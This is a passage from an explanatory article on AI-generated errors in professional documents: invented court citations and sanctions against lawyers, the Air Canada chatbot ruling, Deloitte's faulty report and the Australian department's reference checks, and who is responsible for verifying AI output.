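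Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They often can't afford a lawyer and may not know how to look up a case. Lawyers have no such excuse, and courts have penalised them since 2023, when a Manhattan judge sanctioned two who had filed a brief containing cases made up by ChatGPT.

Recent penalties vary widely. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge found fictitious citations in three filings in a Massachusetts dispute over insurance cover. The judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, apologised to a court for a filing that cited incorrect cases and misquoted the bankruptcy code.

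A lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, which were real. According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, his firm had an AI policy and had given training to over 200 people. The lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself, while the firm was not penalised. Like Deloitte's first list of corrections, his changed how the sources were presented without revisiting the argument that relied on them.

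The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments in England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented. In a criminal case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot the transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge weep. Checking citations would not have caught the problem with that statement, which was that the officer asked a model to write what the court would take as a victim's own words.

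A senior prosecutor also cited a precedent in the High Court that did not exist. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to a passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. If the Guardian is right, she may have meant only to search, then used the answer on the results page without opening a judgment. A company that tells staff not to use chatbots for research can have the same problem if their search engine generates answers.

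### A chatbot's promise

A company can be responsible for what its customer-service bot says, even if its official policy is different. In the best-known ruling, from February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot told Jake Moffatt about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot had said he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. A page linked from that answer said the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

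Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts or establish that the chatbot ran on a language model. Moffatt used it in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and it makes the company responsible for checking the chatbot's answers, since customers may rely on them. For refund rules, a company can have the model identify the question and ordinary software return the approved text, much as the strict database systems don't let a model handle the figures.

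### Checks that organisations have described

After the Australian report, the department checked the references one by one, which Deloitte had not done. Staff entered each footnote in a table, looked for the work, and marked it "Accurate" or "Review required", with a note and usually a link. In one table, which has 45 entries for 44 footnotes, they marked 32 entries accurate and 13 for review. They could not find four of the works. Many of the others marked for review had a wrong date or misspelled authors' names, and in one footnote Deloitte had named the wrong parliamentary committee.

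This is the most detailed record of a source check in any of these cases, but it also shows the limits of such checks. Staff already knew that the report contained invented material, yet they still let errors through. In the second table, two footnotes evidently cite the same work, with the same page numbers, once as a book chapter and once as a journal article, and staff marked both accurate. They also passed, three times, a web address ending in "dewr.gov.au+2", which looks like a label copied from a chat assistant. The tables record only whether a reference is correct, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

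Ten days after the story about Deloitte's health plan, Newfoundland and Labrador's procurement agency added AI provisions to its standard contract documents, and in January 2026 it introduced new forms. Suppliers must now declare every intended use of AI before they can win a contract. The province may assess the risks before or after the award and may require a supplier to switch off an AI function. The minister responsible said the government may also audit how suppliers use AI, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*.

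A client can use a supplier's declaration of AI use to decide what to check, but someone still has to check whether the cited papers exist. The declaration depends on the supplier knowing how its staff use AI. Deloitte's Australian team had permission for one use of AI but also used it in other ways that the client didn't know about.

Another case in the same province suggests checking the final version of a document. The province's ten-year education plan also contained false references, but the two professors who led the work said the errors were probably introduced within government after they submitted their draft. If they are right, even a perfect check of that draft would have missed the errors. The education department later called the AI-generated references unacceptable and promised human verification.

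Two public-service organisations have published results from testing a system rather than from repairing a failure. The UK's Government Digital Service tested a chatbot that answers questions from the government's website, and reported in January 2024 that nearly 70% of the users it surveyed found the answers useful. That score alone could have justified a launch, but the service also concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for an official site, and it continued with limited trials.

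The other is Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi and published a study with OpenAI in 2025. There the model checked the clinicians' work, reading their notes during a visit and warning them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent physicians rated a sample of them. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI supplied the model and had an interest in the result, but other organisations could copy the design, in which some staff work without the tool and people outside the team judge the results.

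Engineers' accounts, such as Wu's of the Apple sales system, often describe a design without giving its error rate. None of the consulting firms has published the share of errors its reviewers caught, before or after its failure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new checks work.

### Who is responsible for checking

The clearest rules come from courts. In State v. Smith, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found citations to two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide where the cases came from, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

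A 2026 change to one US state's court rules, described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), similarly requires verification that the authorities cited in a filing exist and that the citations are accurate. Unlike with rules about AI, a court can enforce such rules by checking the document, without finding out which software someone used. A filing that describes real cases wrongly can still satisfy them, although lawyers have other duties not to mislead a court.

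Accounting has general guidance but fewer specific duties. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), whose framework many companies use to design their internal controls, has published guidance on generative AI. Ghani, an accounting manager writing for the professional body ACCA, says it calls for extra controls to address transparency, validation and ethical safeguards. The guidance is not law, and it leaves each company to decide who signs off what.

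For automated matching of transactions, Ghani recommends that people inspect both the items the system holds back and some of those it matched with high confidence. A busy team would skip the second group, which is where silent errors end up. For reports, he recommends approved tools, clear labels on AI-written text, manual checks of sources and a review of whether the figures make sense together. He argues that the last two would have prevented the consultancy failures. That is probably right for EY's $200 billion and Deloitte's invented books, but for KPMG a reviewer would also have had to compare each source with the claim it was cited for. The article also shows how easily unsupported figures spread, since it attributes an estimate of $67 billion in business losses from hallucinations to "multiple studies" without naming any.

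In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council warned that the largest accounting firms were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits, Paoli reports. The Canadian regulator's decision shows that consulting work under the same brand can fall outside the oversight that applies to auditors. The Federal Reserve's new guidance on models in banking does not cover generative AI. For many business uses, then, responsibility for checking the work depends on the contract, and a buyer that wants a particular check has to include it there.

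### Failures that nobody outside can see

All these failures became public because somebody outside the organisation could compare the document with its sources. Rudge knew his colleague's work, and a reporter could email the supposed authors. GPTZero's software could search the web for a title. Outsiders don't see an internal sales forecast with an invented growth rate. Its users may never notice the error, and if they do, the company has little reason to tell anyone.

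The survey of executives that Gaetano described shows that internal failures exist, but the public record gives a distorted picture of them. It consists largely of invented references, which are unusually easy to prove because anyone can look up the title. A wrong join in a query or a missing clause in a contract summary may be more common and cost more, but is harder for outsiders to detect.

The record also includes cases that may not have involved AI. Axis Intelligence's incident tracker lists State v. Smith among 48 documented AI failures and names generative AI as the system involved, although the lawyer denied using it for that passage and the court made no finding. Her denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't used. Totals therefore depend on how such cases are counted.

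Successful checks are even less visible than failures, because a reviewer who removes a citation to a nonexistent paper before publication leaves nothing to report. A firm that published its catch rate would also reveal how many errors its tools make, and might lose clients to a competitor that publishes nothing. The absence of published successes is therefore poor evidence that checking fails, and a firm can have a clean public record without checking its output.

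A buyer can get better evidence than news reports by asking a supplier for its records. For a consulting report, that could be a table like the Australian department's, with a column for whether each source supports the claim and the name of the person who read the source. For a system that handles invoices or complaints, it could be how many errors were planted last quarter and how many the reviewers caught.
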